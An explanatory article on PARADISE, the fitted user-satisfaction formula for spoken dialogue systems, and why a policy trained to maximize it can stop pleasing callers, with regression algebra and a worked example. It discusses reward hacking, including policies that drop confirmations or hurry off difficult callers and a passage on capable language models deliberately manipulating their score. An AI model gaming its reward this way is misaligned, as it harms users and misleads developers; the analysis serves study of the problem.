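# Optimizing a fitted model of user satisfaction in dialogue systems: when the prediction stops tracking satisfaction

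## How user satisfaction is turned into a formula and then a reward

A spoken dialogue system is a program that people talk to, usually by telephone, to get something done, such as finding a train or listening to their email. Its builders want to know whether callers like using it. The direct way to find out is a survey after the call, in which callers report their user satisfaction. Surveys take time and volunteers, so in 1997 researchers began to predict the answers from measurements of the call itself, such as its length. They used a satisfaction model, which is a formula fitted to recorded dialogues that takes those measurements (its predictors) and returns an estimate of satisfaction. Some of the same researchers then trained dialogue systems to maximize the estimate. This is a much harder test of a formula than prediction, and the estimate may not still track satisfaction afterwards.

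### Accuracy or speed

The method grew out of a comparison that nobody could settle between two versions of a telephone service for train times. An Italian telecommunications laboratory ran trials of both in 1993, and Danieli and Gerbino reported the results in *Metrics for evaluating dialogue strategies in a spoken language system*. Speech recognition was poor, and in the first trial the system got only about half the words right. One version checked each item with a separate yes-or-no question. The other put its guess into the next question ("At which time do you want to leave from Merano to Roma?") and relied on the caller to object if the guess was wrong.

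| Trial and version | Successful calls | Average turns | Average duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial (20 newcomers), cautious | 77.6% | 20 | 5 min 15 s |
| First trial (20 newcomers), quick | 51.0% | 11 | 3 min 20 s |
| Second trial (15 laboratory staff), cautious | 96.6% | 21 | 5 min 9 s |
| Second trial (15 laboratory staff), quick | 83.3% | 11 | 2 min 59 s |

The cautious version did better on success but worse on speed both times, although some of its extra length came from questions about train services that the quick version could not answer. Walker, Litman and colleagues pointed out in *PARADISE* (1997) that Danieli and Gerbino could not tell which version was better overall, because their analysis did not put success and speed on a common scale. Walker's group, at AT&T Labs, proposed to get the scale from users by collecting dialogues, asking people how satisfied they were,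 and working out statistically how much each measure counts toward their answers. They called the framework PARADISE, for "PARAdigm for DIalogue System Evaluation".

### The formula and its parts

PARADISE defines the performance of a system in a dialogue as

Performance = α · N(κ) − [w₁ · N(c₁) + w₂ · N(c₂) + … + wₙ · N(cₙ)]

where κ (kappa) is a measure of task success, each c is a cost of the dialogue, α and the w's are weights, and N is a rescaling that puts all the measures in the same units.

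To compute kappa, an evaluator writes down in advance the correct value of every item that caller and system must exchange (departure city Torino, time of day evening) and afterwards compares this key with the values that actually got across. If P(A) is the proportion that agree and P(E) the proportion that would agree by chance, then

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance makes it possible to compare tasks of different difficulty. If two systems both reach 80 percent agreement, kappa is 0.6 for the one where half the values would have matched by chance and 0.78 for the one where only a tenth would have. A misunderstanding that the caller corrects before the end of the dialogue does not lower kappa, but it is counted in the dialogue costs.

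The costs cover anything in a dialogue that a designer would want to reduce. Some measure efficiency, such as the number of turns or the elapsed time, and others measure quality, such as the number of utterances used to repair a misunderstanding. Later versions of the formula also included predictors that designers want to increase, most importantly the mean recognition score, which measures how well the system understood the user's speech across a dialogue.

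The rescaling N turns each measure into a Z-score:

N(x) = (x − mean of x) / (standard deviation of x)

A dialogue of average length then scores 0 for length, and one that is a standard deviation longer scores 1. Without this step, weights on seconds and utterances would not be comparable. The mean and standard deviation come from the recorded dialogues, so each weight is relative to how much its measure varied in those recordings.

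The weights come from multiple linear regression. Given a set of dialogues with known survey scores, it finds the weights that minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and reported satisfaction. Walker and colleagues run it twice, first with every candidate predictor and then with only those that have a statistically significant link to satisfaction. Hajdinjak and Mihelič warn in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* (2006) that when two predictors correlate above about 0.7, small variations in the data can have a large effect on the weights, and they advise removing the redundant one. A measure that users care about can therefore be missing from the final formula because it correlated with another measure.

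How well the formula fits is usually summed up in the explained variance, R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations of satisfaction from its mean)

An R² of 1 means that the formula reproduces every survey score, and 0 means that it does no better than guessing the average each time. With an R² of 0.4, three fifths of the variation in scores comes from things outside the formula, including noise. Researchers can also compute R² on dialogues held back from the fitting, to guard against a formula that has merely memorized its data. But these dialogues come from the same system, behaving in the same way, as the ones used for fitting.

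### What the survey asks

The formula is fitted to survey answers, so any flaws in the survey carry over to it. In 1998 the PARADISE group applied the method to two working systems, ELVIS for email and TOOT for train schedules. *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Agents with PARADISE*, by Walker, Litman and colleagues, includes the ELVIS questionnaire. It asks whether the system was easy to understand, understood the caller, and was slow to reply. It also asks whether the message was easy to find, whether the pace was right, whether the caller knew what to say at each point, and whether the system behaved as expected. The last two questions ask how the system compares with touch-tone voice mail and whether the caller would use it regularly. Most answers range from "almost never" to "almost always". The researchers converted the answers to numbers from 1 to 5 and added them up. Hajdinjak and Mihelič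 used an eight-question version without the touch-tone item, so their totals run from 8 to 40.

Hajdinjak and Mihelič report a criticism of adding up the answers. Hone and Graham argued in 2000 that a sum makes sense only if there is evidence that all the items measure the same thing. Questions about whether the synthetic voice was pleasant and whether a message was easy to find don't seem to, so two systems can reach the same total by pleasing callers in different ways. Testing the formula still means treating the survey total as the true measure of satisfaction, because that total is what the formula predicts.

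### From formula to reward

At many points in a call, a dialogue system has more than one reasonable option. It might ask for one item at a time (system-initiative) or let the caller speak freely (mixed-initiative). It might read out the first matching message or summarize them all. A policy specifies what the system does next in every state the dialogue can be in. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a good policy from experience, and it needs a reward, a number that the policy should make as large as possible.

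The PARADISE formula produces a performance score that can serve as a reward. In the 1998 case studies, Walker and colleagues proposed feeding this score back to the system so that it could learn from its own dialogues. Walker (2000) did this with ELVIS in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*.

One difficulty is that the score arrives only when the dialogue is over, while the choices that produced it came earlier. Walker's method passes the score backwards. Each completed dialogue ends in a final state whose value is its performance score. The value of taking action a in an earlier state S is then

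U(a, S) = Σ P(S′ | S, a) · max U(a′, S′)

that is, the value of the best action a′ available in each possible next state S′, averaged according to how often action a led there in the logged dialogues. Suppose that opening with step-by-step questions led to a smooth call scoring 0.5 in 80 percent of cases and to a muddled one scoring −0.5 in the rest. That opening is worth 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. If letting the caller speak freely led to the smooth ending only 60 percent of the time, it is worth 0.1, and the learned policy opens with step-by-step questions. In a longer dialogue the computer repeats the calculation, one step further back each time, until the values stop changing much.

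No satisfaction rating enters this calculation. The output of the formula has taken its place.

### Doing without the ratings

Walker and colleagues wrote in their 1997 paper that once the weights are known, "user satisfaction ratings no longer need to be collected", because the predictors are enough to estimate them. The whole argument depends on this remark. It is fairly harmless when applied to evaluation, and not having to collect ratings is the main practical attraction of a formula. But in the next paragraph, Walker and colleagues told researchers to be cautious about applying a formula to other agents or tasks, and to re-estimate it over many of both.

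The 1998 case studies repeated the remark and also proposed using the formula as feedback for learning. In 2000 Walker listed the same point as an advantage of the approach, in a paper that used the formula as the reward. Together, the two ideas remove the only direct check on the prediction just as a policy begins to maximize it. A policy that has learned to behave differently is, for practical purposes, another agent, which is the case the 1997 caution was about.

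Walker did not follow this advice herself, and surveyed the people who tried the trained version of ELVIS. The formula also still required asking users something, since the ELVIS version used callers' own reports of whether they had completed the task instead of kappa. But the method as described does not require a second survey, and a developer who took the advice literally would not run one.

The general worry is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes his observation that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once people use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The law describes a tendency, and the collapse can happen in several ways. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows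 that even in a very simple model, its severity depends on how the measure's errors are distributed. The law is therefore a reason to examine satisfaction models, but it can't by itself establish that any of them failed.

Regression on recorded dialogues is a reasonable way to predict how satisfied a caller will be after a given dialogue, provided that new dialogues resemble the old ones. But the fitted weights may be badly wrong as estimates of how much more satisfied callers would be if the system deliberately changed one of the predictors, because the recorded dialogues are observational data, in which nobody set the predictors by experiment.

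In the recordings, long calls may have gone with low satisfaction mainly because poor recognition caused both the length and the annoyance. Length then predicts dissatisfaction quite well, but a policy that shortens calls by dropping confirmation questions will raise its predicted score without improving recognition, and it may send more people to the wrong station. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same problem for language models, where longer answers may tend to be better only because length and quality both come from having more to say. The weight on the recognition score would be a sound guide to action if misrecognition is what annoys people, because a policy that gets callers to speak in ways the recognizer can handle should then please them. Walker's 2000 paper calls the structure behind PARADISE a "causal model of performance", so the hope was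 clearly for causal weights like this one, but regression alone cannot distinguish them from weights that only reflect a correlation.

### The claim to be tested

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true goal in the behavior of some base policy. Under its definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy does worse on the true goal than the base policy did. In dialogue, the base policy is the system that produced the recordings, the proxy is the satisfaction model, and the true goal is the survey score. Reward hacking would mean that callers rate the trained system below the one it replaced.

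A satisfaction model could fail without meeting that demanding standard. Suppose training raises the predicted score by six points and the survey score by one. Callers are better off, so this isn't reward hacking, but the prediction has stopped tracking satisfaction and would mislead a developer who relied on it. The weaker claim to be tested is that predicted satisfaction stops tracking reported satisfaction when a policy maximizes a fitted satisfaction model.

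A predicted gain that real users' ratings do not match would be evidence for the weaker claim, as would a formula that explains much less of the variation in satisfaction after training than before. A marked change in the weights when the formula is refitted to the trained policy's dialogues would also support it, but less directly, since weights can shift for other reasons, such as a new group of users. Evidence against the claim would be a rise in reported satisfaction about as large as the formula predicted, along with a fit that held up on the new dialogues. A rise in the predicted score alone is not evidence either way, because the training was meant to raise it. If reported satisfaction rises, that rules out reward hacking, but the weaker claim remains open until someone compares the reported rise with the predicted one.

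In 1998, Walker and colleagues described a way to test their formula's predictions. The formula gave the largest weight to the mean recognition score, so they suggested installing a better speech recognizer, repeating the experiments with new users, and checking whether performance rose by the predicted amount. They had no better recognizer available and did not run the test.

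## Why a formula that predicts satisfaction can fail when it is maximized

Whether a better recognizer would have raised satisfaction by the predicted amount depends on why good recognition and happy callers went together in the recordings. Regression establishes only that they did. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimizing a measure can break its connection to the goal. For a satisfaction model they look like this:

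- Regressional: some calls score high because the formula happens to overrate them, so picking high scorers also picks overrated calls.
- Causal: the policy changes a predictor that went along with satisfaction but did not produce it.
- Extremal: the policy produces calls unlike any in the recordings, and the fitted relation does not hold for them.
- Adversarial: an agent with goals of its own exploits the measure.

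The causal failure is the most serious of the four for a satisfaction model, because nothing in the fitting procedure guards against it. The regressional failure is nearly harmless, because least squares already corrects for it. How much the extremal and adversarial failures matter depends on how much freedom the policy has.

### Picking overrated calls

In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of the regressional failure, the measure equals the goal plus random noise. Suppose a supervisor listens to calls and guesses each caller's survey total, and each guess equals the true total plus an independent error. If the totals and errors are normally distributed with variances of 25 and 15, then calls that the supervisor rates 8 points above average will really be about 8 × 25 / (25 + 15) = 5 points above it, and the other 3 points will be error in the guesses. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect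 unavoidable for any inexact measure.

A satisfaction model is also inexact, but fitting it by least squares leaves its errors uncorrelated with its predictions. (If they were correlated, stretching or shrinking all the predictions would reduce the squared error further.) So if the true relation is linear, calls with a predicted total of 32 have an average reported total of 32, and even the calls with the highest predictions are rated as high as predicted, on average. Because the errors are uncorrelated with the predictions, the predictions vary less than the ratings. With an R² of 0.39, which Walker obtained for ELVIS, their standard deviation is only 62 percent of that of the ratings.

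The algebra is short. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study a proxy that equals the goal plus a discrepancy, all measured from their averages. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the discrepancy and c the covariance of the two. In the normally distributed case, if selection keeps only cases whose proxy score exceeds some high threshold m, the goal in those cases averages about

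m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The supervisor's errors are independent of the truth, so c is 0 and the factor is 25/40. For a least-squares prediction, c equals −b, so the factor is (a − b) / (a − b), or 1. The formula overrates unhappy callers and underrates happy ones by just enough to keep high predictions accurate on average. *Embedded Agency* recommends "just use Bayes!" against this kind of failure, which amounts to discounting a noisy measure before acting on it, and regression does this automatically.

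Majka and El-Mhamdi also prove that as selection gets stricter, the correlation between proxy and goal within the selected cases falls toward zero, whatever the covariance. They call this benign when the goal still rises. So if training a system succeeds and nearly every call gets a high score, the formula will explain less of the remaining variation, even if it is right on average. A fall in R² after training is therefore weak evidence of failure unless the average prediction is also off.

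Least squares offers no such protection against errors in the weights themselves. A regression on a few hundred calls will overestimate some weights and underestimate others, and a policy that maximizes the formula relies most on the overestimated ones. This is the optimizer's curse, which *Valuing Winners* (2026) traces to work by Smith and Winkler in 2006. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates it to overfitting, since a decision that looks best on the data used to choose it will tend to do worse on new data. In an extreme case constructed in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), every policy has a true gain of zero, yet the fitted model still predicts a gain for the policy it ranks highest.

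A rough calculation suggests that this curse is mild for a satisfaction model. Suppose the predictors are uncorrelated and a policy can shift their averages equally easily in any direction. It will shift them in proportion to the estimated weights, errors included. The share of the predicted gain that is pure estimation error is then about

k(1 − R²) / [(n − k − 1)R²]

for k predictors and n dialogues. With four predictors, an R² of 0.39 and 200 dialogues, which is roughly the situation of ELVIS, the share is 3 percent. With 50 dialogues it is 14 percent. The real figure will be somewhat higher, because a stepwise regression first picks the predictors that looked best in the same data.

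The estimated value of the trained policy is more affected by chance than the weights are. ELVIS had 1,062,882 possible policies and 219 training dialogues, so the highest-scoring policy probably owed part of its lead to chance. A developer can remove this error by running the chosen policy and applying the formula to the new logs, but this doesn't correct a wrong weight.

### Weights that are not effects

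Estimation error shrinks as recordings accumulate, but confounding does not. Let the common cause behind long, unhappy calls (the confounder) be something missing from the logs, namely how hard a time the caller has, because of a noisy line, say, or a complicated request. If the regression includes length but leaves out this difficulty, then

fitted weight = true effect + (confounder's effect × confounder's association with the predictor)

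where the association is the slope from a regression of the confounder on the predictor. Econometricians call this the omitted-variable formula, and the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) presents the second term as the bias in the fitted coefficient.

To put made-up numbers on it, let half the callers have difficulty. Their calls average 6 minutes and everyone else's average 4, with a standard deviation of 1 minute within each group. Difficulty lowers the survey total by 6 points, while each extra minute lowers it by only 0.2. Regressing difficulty (scored 0 or 1) on length gives a slope of 0.25 per minute, so the fitted weight on length is

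−0.2 + (−6 × 0.25) = −1.7 points per minute

The formula works as a prediction, because people whose calls ran a minute longer were about 1.7 points less satisfied on average. But if a policy trained on the formula ends every call two minutes early, predicted satisfaction rises by 3.4 points while actual satisfaction rises by only 0.4, because the noisy lines and complicated requests are still there. Even the 0.4-point gain assumes that callers got what they wanted in the shorter time.

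So far, callers are slightly better off and only the prediction is wrong. Callers are harmed only when there is a trade-off. Suppose the system can save a minute by dropping a confirmation question, but this causes mistakes that lower satisfaction by one point, and the formula weights mistakes correctly. The formula predicts a change of 1.7 − 1 = +0.7 points, but the real change is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. A policy that maximizes the formula will drop the question and make callers less satisfied, which is reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it.

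The underlying mistake is to confuse average satisfaction when calls happen to last four minutes with average satisfaction if the system made every call last four minutes. *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization* (Bertsimas and Kallus, 2016) gives an example in which this kind of difference reverses a decision. A campus shop buys a hoodie for $19 and has sold it at either $20 or $28. Average daily sales were 10/9 at $20 and 1/9 at $28. One consultant assumes that average sales at each price would stay the same if the shop always charged that price. This gives an expected profit of $1.11 a day at $20 and $1.00 at $28, so the consultant recommends $20. In another consultant's model, the shop charged $20 mostly on days when customers were more willing than usual to pay $28. Expected profit is then $1.07 a day at $20 and $1.36 at $28, so this consultant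 recommends $28. Both models reproduce the sales records exactly, so no amount of further records of the same kind could show which is right, but setting the price by coin toss for a few weeks might.

Adding predictors reduces the bias somewhat. When a regression includes other measures, bias comes only from the association between confounder and predictor that remains when those measures are held fixed, as the version of the formula in *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022) shows. A satisfaction model that includes a recognition score, for example, already accounts for much of the effect of noisy lines. *Long Story Short* (2021) makes the related point that omitted variables can cause less bias when the measured ones explain more of the outcome. With an R² of 0.39, omitted variables could still cause substantial bias,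 although some of the unexplained 61 percent is surely noise that nobody could have measured.

The causal model behind PARADISE came from the researchers' judgment, and the regression estimated weights for that model without testing it. Walker was aware of at least one possible confounder, task difficulty. She expected elapsed time to generalize poorly because it depends on how difficult the task is. No measure of length remained in her final formula, so the hypothetical above does not describe ELVIS.

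Another term in that formula looks odd, though. It gives a positive weight, 0.15, to the share of utterances that the system rejected with a message like "I'm sorry I didn't understand you", which hardly anybody enjoys hearing. A likely explanation is that the recognition score, which is also in the formula, already takes rejections into account. The positive weight then reflects differences between calls with equal recognition scores, and among those, calls with more rejections may have fewer outright misunderstandings. If this correlation were treated as a causal effect, it would be a reason to reject more of what callers say. ELVIS could not act on it directly, because how it handled rejections was not among the choices it learned, but a system with more freedom could.

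ELVIS chose its strategies at random while collecting training data, so the differences in recognition between strategies were effects of the strategies. But nobody randomized recognition itself, so the link from recognition to satisfaction was still a correlation and could be confounded. Comparing the callers' own ratings across the randomized strategies would have avoided relying on that link.

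Research on how people adapt to scoring rules has encountered the same problem. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) calls a response "improvement" if it raises the outcome and "gaming" if it changes the prediction without changing the outcome. Ending calls early is mostly gaming by this standard, and Manheim and Garrabrant would call it metric manipulation. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) cites a proof that learning to reward improvement requires solving a causal inference problem. A better regression on the same recordings is therefore not enough for a satisfaction model. The developer needs an experiment or defensible assumptions about cause and effect.

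### Calls that nobody has rated

Even when a weight measures a true effect, it may hold only within the range of the recorded calls. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions of this extremal failure. In one, the formula is simpler than reality, and the error stays small until optimization reaches regions where the omitted part is large. In the other, the relation itself changes past some point. Call length could produce both. Satisfaction may fall steadily between three minutes and eight, and a straight line will fit that well. It may also level off among shorter calls, which a straight line can't represent. Below the minimum time needed to complete the task, shorter calls are worse, so the relation reverses, but the straight line still predicts the highest satisfaction for a call that ends immediately.

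A trained policy can cause the formula to fail this way even when every predictor stays within its usual range. The recordings may contain many short calls and many badly recognized ones but almost none that are both, because poor recognition makes calls long. A system that ends calls early when it recognizes speech poorly will produce many calls that are both. A linear formula adds the credit for brevity to the penalty for poor recognition, so it might give these calls a respectable score even though few or no callers have rated one.

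Laidlaw and colleagues report a similar failure in a traffic simulator, where a few automated cars influence the flow of human drivers. Among ordinary drivers, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so average speed looks like a good reward. The policy that maximized it used the automated cars to block the on-ramps. Highway traffic moved freely while the cars behind the blockage stood still, and the score based on total commute time was about 25 times worse than under ordinary driving. Real drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp, so the original correlation did not reveal this problem. A telephone system could similarly improve its averages by getting rid of the callers it serves worst.

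*Embedded Agency* compares the regressional failure to interpolation and the extremal failure to extrapolation, and notes that the extremal one is harder to anticipate because the change can be abrupt. Validation on held-back dialogues does not reveal it in advance, because those dialogues came from the same system as the ones used to fit the formula.

### Exploiting errors without intent

Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial failure involves agents whose goals differ from those of whoever set the measure. A table of action values in a telephone system has no goals in that sense, but one subtype, the non-causal cobra effect, still fits well. In this subtype, someone ties an agent's goal to a measure, and the agent's own selection then makes the regressional or extremal failure worse. (The name comes from a story about a bounty on cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed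 them.) Training a policy on a satisfaction model directly makes the measure the policy's goal.

A system can learn to exploit the formula's errors without intending to. The reward for a dialogue equals the satisfaction it produced plus the formula's error. During training, the system tries different actions, and those with higher rewards become more likely, whether the reward rose because of satisfaction or error. So if the formula overrates some type of call, and the system can produce that type more easily than it can please people, training will make those calls more common. A human designer would see at once that a rule like "hang up on anyone with a strong accent" was wrong, but the training procedure has no information that would reveal the problem.

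How far such a search can go depends on the options available. ELVIS learned which of two initiative styles to use and chose among three ways of summarizing a folder and three ways of reading out messages. Perhaps none of these options could raise predicted satisfaction without raising actual satisfaction. A language model that composes its own sentences has far more options, and a capable one might work out how it is scored and deliberately manipulate the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes such manipulation as unlikely in its experiments, because the models of 2022 were not powerful enough, and cautions against extrapolating its results to models that are.

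### When maximizing the formula does work

Maximizing a satisfaction model can still succeed. Suppose each predictor causes satisfaction, its weight equals its effect over the whole range the policy explores, and the policy does no harm in ways the formula leaves out. Then the policy with the highest predicted satisfaction also has the highest average satisfaction. This holds even when R² is low, because the unexplained part averages out over many callers.

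Those conditions are too strict to expect in practice, so it helps to know what follows from weaker ones. One is that the policy stays close to the recorded behavior. Laidlaw and colleagues proved a guarantee of this kind, and Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, proved a related one in which the penalty for moving away is smaller. Let r be the correlation between proxy and goal in the recordings, and z the rise in the average proxy score, in standard deviations. Then the rise in the goal, also in standard deviations, is at least

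r·z − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − z²)

Here χ² measures how much the mix of calls has changed. It is the average over the recorded calls of (p/q − 1)², where p is the frequency of a call's type under the new policy and q is its frequency in the recordings.

For a formula with an R² of 0.39, r is about 0.62. If the policy only makes each type of recorded call more or less common in proportion to its score, χ² equals z² and the penalty disappears. A rise of half a standard deviation in the score then guarantees a rise of 0.31 standard deviations in satisfaction, which is what least squares would predict. But if the policy also changes the mix in other ways, so that χ² is 0.5, the guarantee drops to 0.31 − 0.39 = −0.08. Satisfaction may still rise, but the correlation no longer rules out a fall. There is no guarantee for calls that never occurred in the recordings.

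Staying close to the recorded data protects against confounding only if the data include the confounder, because a "type of call" in this calculation has to cover everything that affects satisfaction, including how difficult the caller is. A system that hurries difficult callers off the line produces many short calls with difficult callers. Such calls were rare before, so the true χ² is large and the guarantee correctly disappears. If the logs don't record difficulty, a developer who computes χ² from them sees only that short calls have become more common, and will think the policy is much closer to the recordings than it is.

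Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why maximizing a proxy reward often starts to lower the true reward only late in training. They represent every possible policy as a point in a many-sided solid and every reward as a direction in that space. Inside the solid, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward if the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. Eventually the path reaches a face of the solid, which represents a limit on what any policy can do. It then continues along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, and that direction may lower the true reward.

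In a telephone system, early training might both improve recognition and shorten calls. Once the prompts are as easy to answer as they can be, recognition stops improving, and the only way to raise the score is to shorten calls further. If the formula's weight on call length mostly reflects confounding, satisfaction then stops rising or starts to fall.

Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of their experiments. They used small artificial environments with randomly generated rewards, so the figure can't be applied directly to dialogue systems, but it suggests that the reversal is common but not typical. They also derived a safe stopping point that can be used if the angle between the proxy and the true reward has a known upper limit. Stopping there prevented the fall in every experiment, but gave up an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward,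 depending on the environment. For a satisfaction model, setting that limit would require some evidence about the true effects.

Whether maximization fails also depends on how extreme the errors can be. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls only slowly as its size increases, a very high reward almost always comes from an enormous error. In the limit, selecting for high reward then yields no more utility than not selecting at all. If the error is light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, stronger selection raises utility without bound. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) similarly finds that optimization stays useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error, and becomes harmful as the error's tail gets heavier.

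A satisfaction formula built on predictors such as task completion, recognition accuracy and call length has a highest possible score, because completion and accuracy cannot exceed 100% and a call cannot be shorter than zero seconds. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic version of the failure. The formula can still be wrong by a few points, however, and on a survey that runs from 8 to 40, a few points may be the most that optimization could gain.

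The favorable results also depend on the error being independent of the goal, which Kwa and colleagues say seems not to hold in practice. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* makes the same assumption. Dropping it can change the results in unexpected ways. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. Selecting hard on the proxy then drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. Confounding creates a similar dependence in dialogue, since when a policy hurries callers along, the formula most overrates the calls of those who were having the worst time.

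An imperfect formula can also be safe to use if the system's capabilities are limited. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. It also proves that if the agent's capabilities are constrained enough, some proxy will improve on the status quo, however little information is available. The paper calls this second result Goldilocks' law. Early dialogue systems were extremely constrained learning systems.

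With so few options, the weights don't have to be right. Bertsimas and Kallus stress that the quality of the decision is what matters, and that a wrong model can still lead to a good one. In another version of the hoodie example, the regression misjudges demand at both prices and still picks the better price. When they tested the approach on real data about setting interest rates, they could not show in some settings that decisions based on plain prediction were worse than the best available. In other settings they could, and there a method that corrected for confounding recovered 36 to 70 percent of the lost profit. To choose between two ways of opening a call, a dialogue policy needs only a correct prediction of which one will satisfy callers more. A formula with badly confounded weights may well get that right even if it is far off about the size of the difference.

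## A worked example using PARADISE's illustrative data

Even the ranking can be wrong, and the data that Walker and colleagues used to introduce PARADISE show how. Their 1997 paper contains sixteen dialogues, eight with each of two agents that give train times. Agent A works like the cautious version of the Italian service, and Agent B works like the quick one. Walker and colleagues made up the numbers to illustrate the method, as they state in the paper.

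| Agent | Kappa | Repair utterances | All utterances | Satisfaction (1–6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 15 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 20 | 5 |
| A | 1 | 10 | 23 | 4 |
| A | 1 | 20 | 40 | 3 |
| A | 1 | 30 | 46 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 30 | 50 | 2 |
| A | 1 | 30 | 52 | 2 |
| A | 1 | 36 | 50 | 2 |
| B | 0.46 | 18 | 40 | 2 |
| B | 0.46 | 22 | 50 | 1 |
| A | 0.46 | 30 | 75 | 1 |
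| B | 0.19 | 18 | 34 | 2 |
| B | 0.19 | 18 | 45 | 1 |
| A | 0.19 | 30 | 60 | 1 |

Kappa takes only three values because each call has to convey just four items (two cities, a time of day and a departure time). Chance agreement in the paper's example is 0.079, so a call that gets one of the four items right has a kappa of (0.25 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) = 0.19, and a call that gets two right has a kappa of 0.46.

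### The original regression

In a first regression with all three measures, the number of utterances has no significant effect, largely because it correlates at 0.91 with the number of repairs. Walker and colleagues drop it and fit the formula again:

Performance = 0.40 · N(κ) − 0.78 · N(repairs)

Recomputing the regression from the table gives the same weights, and the formula explains 92 percent of the variance in satisfaction. Agent A's average score is −0.44 and Agent B's is 0.44. Walker and colleagues call this a trend in B's favor because the difference is significant only at the 0.07 level.

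The scores are in standard deviations of satisfaction. In points on the six-point scale, the same formula is

predicted rating = 3.33 + 2.12 · κ − 0.116 · repairs

The formula predicts an average satisfaction of 1.9 for Agent A and 3.6 for Agent B. The averages in the table are 2.0 and 3.5, so the formula describes both agents well.

Walker and colleagues then use the weights to decide which agent has the better way of repairing a misheard departure city. In the invented data, Agent A ends up with the right city in 78 calls out of 100 and Agent B in 51. But B's method takes fewer repair utterances, and the formula scores it at 0.45, against −0.28 for A's. They conclude that an agent with a choice between the two should use B's. That may be good advice if callers really hate repairs, but it means accepting many more wrong cities in exchange for shorter repairs, and the regression alone determines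 how many wrong cities a shorter repair is worth.

### An agent that never repairs anything

Suppose a third agent takes this trade as far as it will go. Agent C listens to the caller's first request, guesses whatever it didn't catch, and reads out a train at once. (The 1997 paper has an unrelated Agent C, which skips confirmation in a different task.) It gets one item in four right, so its kappa is 0.19, and it has no repairs. The average kappa in the table is 0.747, with a sample standard deviation of 0.348. For repairs the figures are 18.53 and 12.30. Agent C's score is therefore

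0.40 × (0.19 − 0.747) / 0.348 − 0.78 × (0 − 18.53) / 12.30
= 0.40 × (−1.60) − 0.78 × (−1.51)
= 0.54

This beats both original agents and corresponds to a rating of about 3.7 out of 6. The three users in the table with a kappa of 0.19 gave ratings of 1, 1 and 2.

The score is high because the formula penalizes errors lightly relative to repairs. Going from four correct items to one lowers the predicted rating by 2.12 × 0.81 = 1.7 points, about as much as 15 repair utterances do. Most of Agent A's calls contain twice that many. An agent that avoids repairs altogether can therefore give most callers the wrong train and still get a higher predicted rating than Agent A.

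Agent C's lead over Agent B is small and would not pass a significance test. But a learning system doesn't have to choose one agent for every caller. Four of Agent B's eight calls go very well, with an average rating of 5.5, and four go badly, with an average of 1.5. Suppose a policy could tell early which calls were going badly and switch to Agent C's behavior in those. The predicted average would rise from 3.6 to 4.5. If the callers who were switched rated the system 1, the actual average would fall from 3.5 to 3.25, which is reward hacking in the strict sense. If they rated it 2, the actual average would rise to 3.75, a gain of 0.25 instead of the predicted 0.9. The formula overestimates satisfaction in both cases, but nobody has collected the ratings that would show whether callers end up worse off.

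### What the sixteen dialogues leave out

Both of Agent C's values lie within the table's ranges, which are 0.19 to 1 for kappa and 0 to 36 for repairs, but their combination is new. Every dialogue with a kappa below 1 has at least 18 repairs, and every dialogue with three repairs or fewer has a kappa of 1. The University of Texas at Austin's *Extrapolation Beyond the Range of the Data* points out that this kind of extrapolation is harder to detect than going past the end of a single scale. A plot will reveal it with two predictors but may not with ten.

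Leverage is a standard way to check for extrapolation. It measures how far a point lies from the center of the data, taking into account how the predictors vary together. Ash, Lancaster and Gotwalt (2022), in *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles*, describe two common rules. A prediction counts as extrapolation if its leverage exceeds the highest in the data, or if it exceeds two or three times the average. Agent C's leverage is 0.49, while the highest in the table is 0.28 and the average is 0.19. Its prediction is therefore extrapolation under the first rule, and under the second if the threshold is twice the average but not if it is three times.

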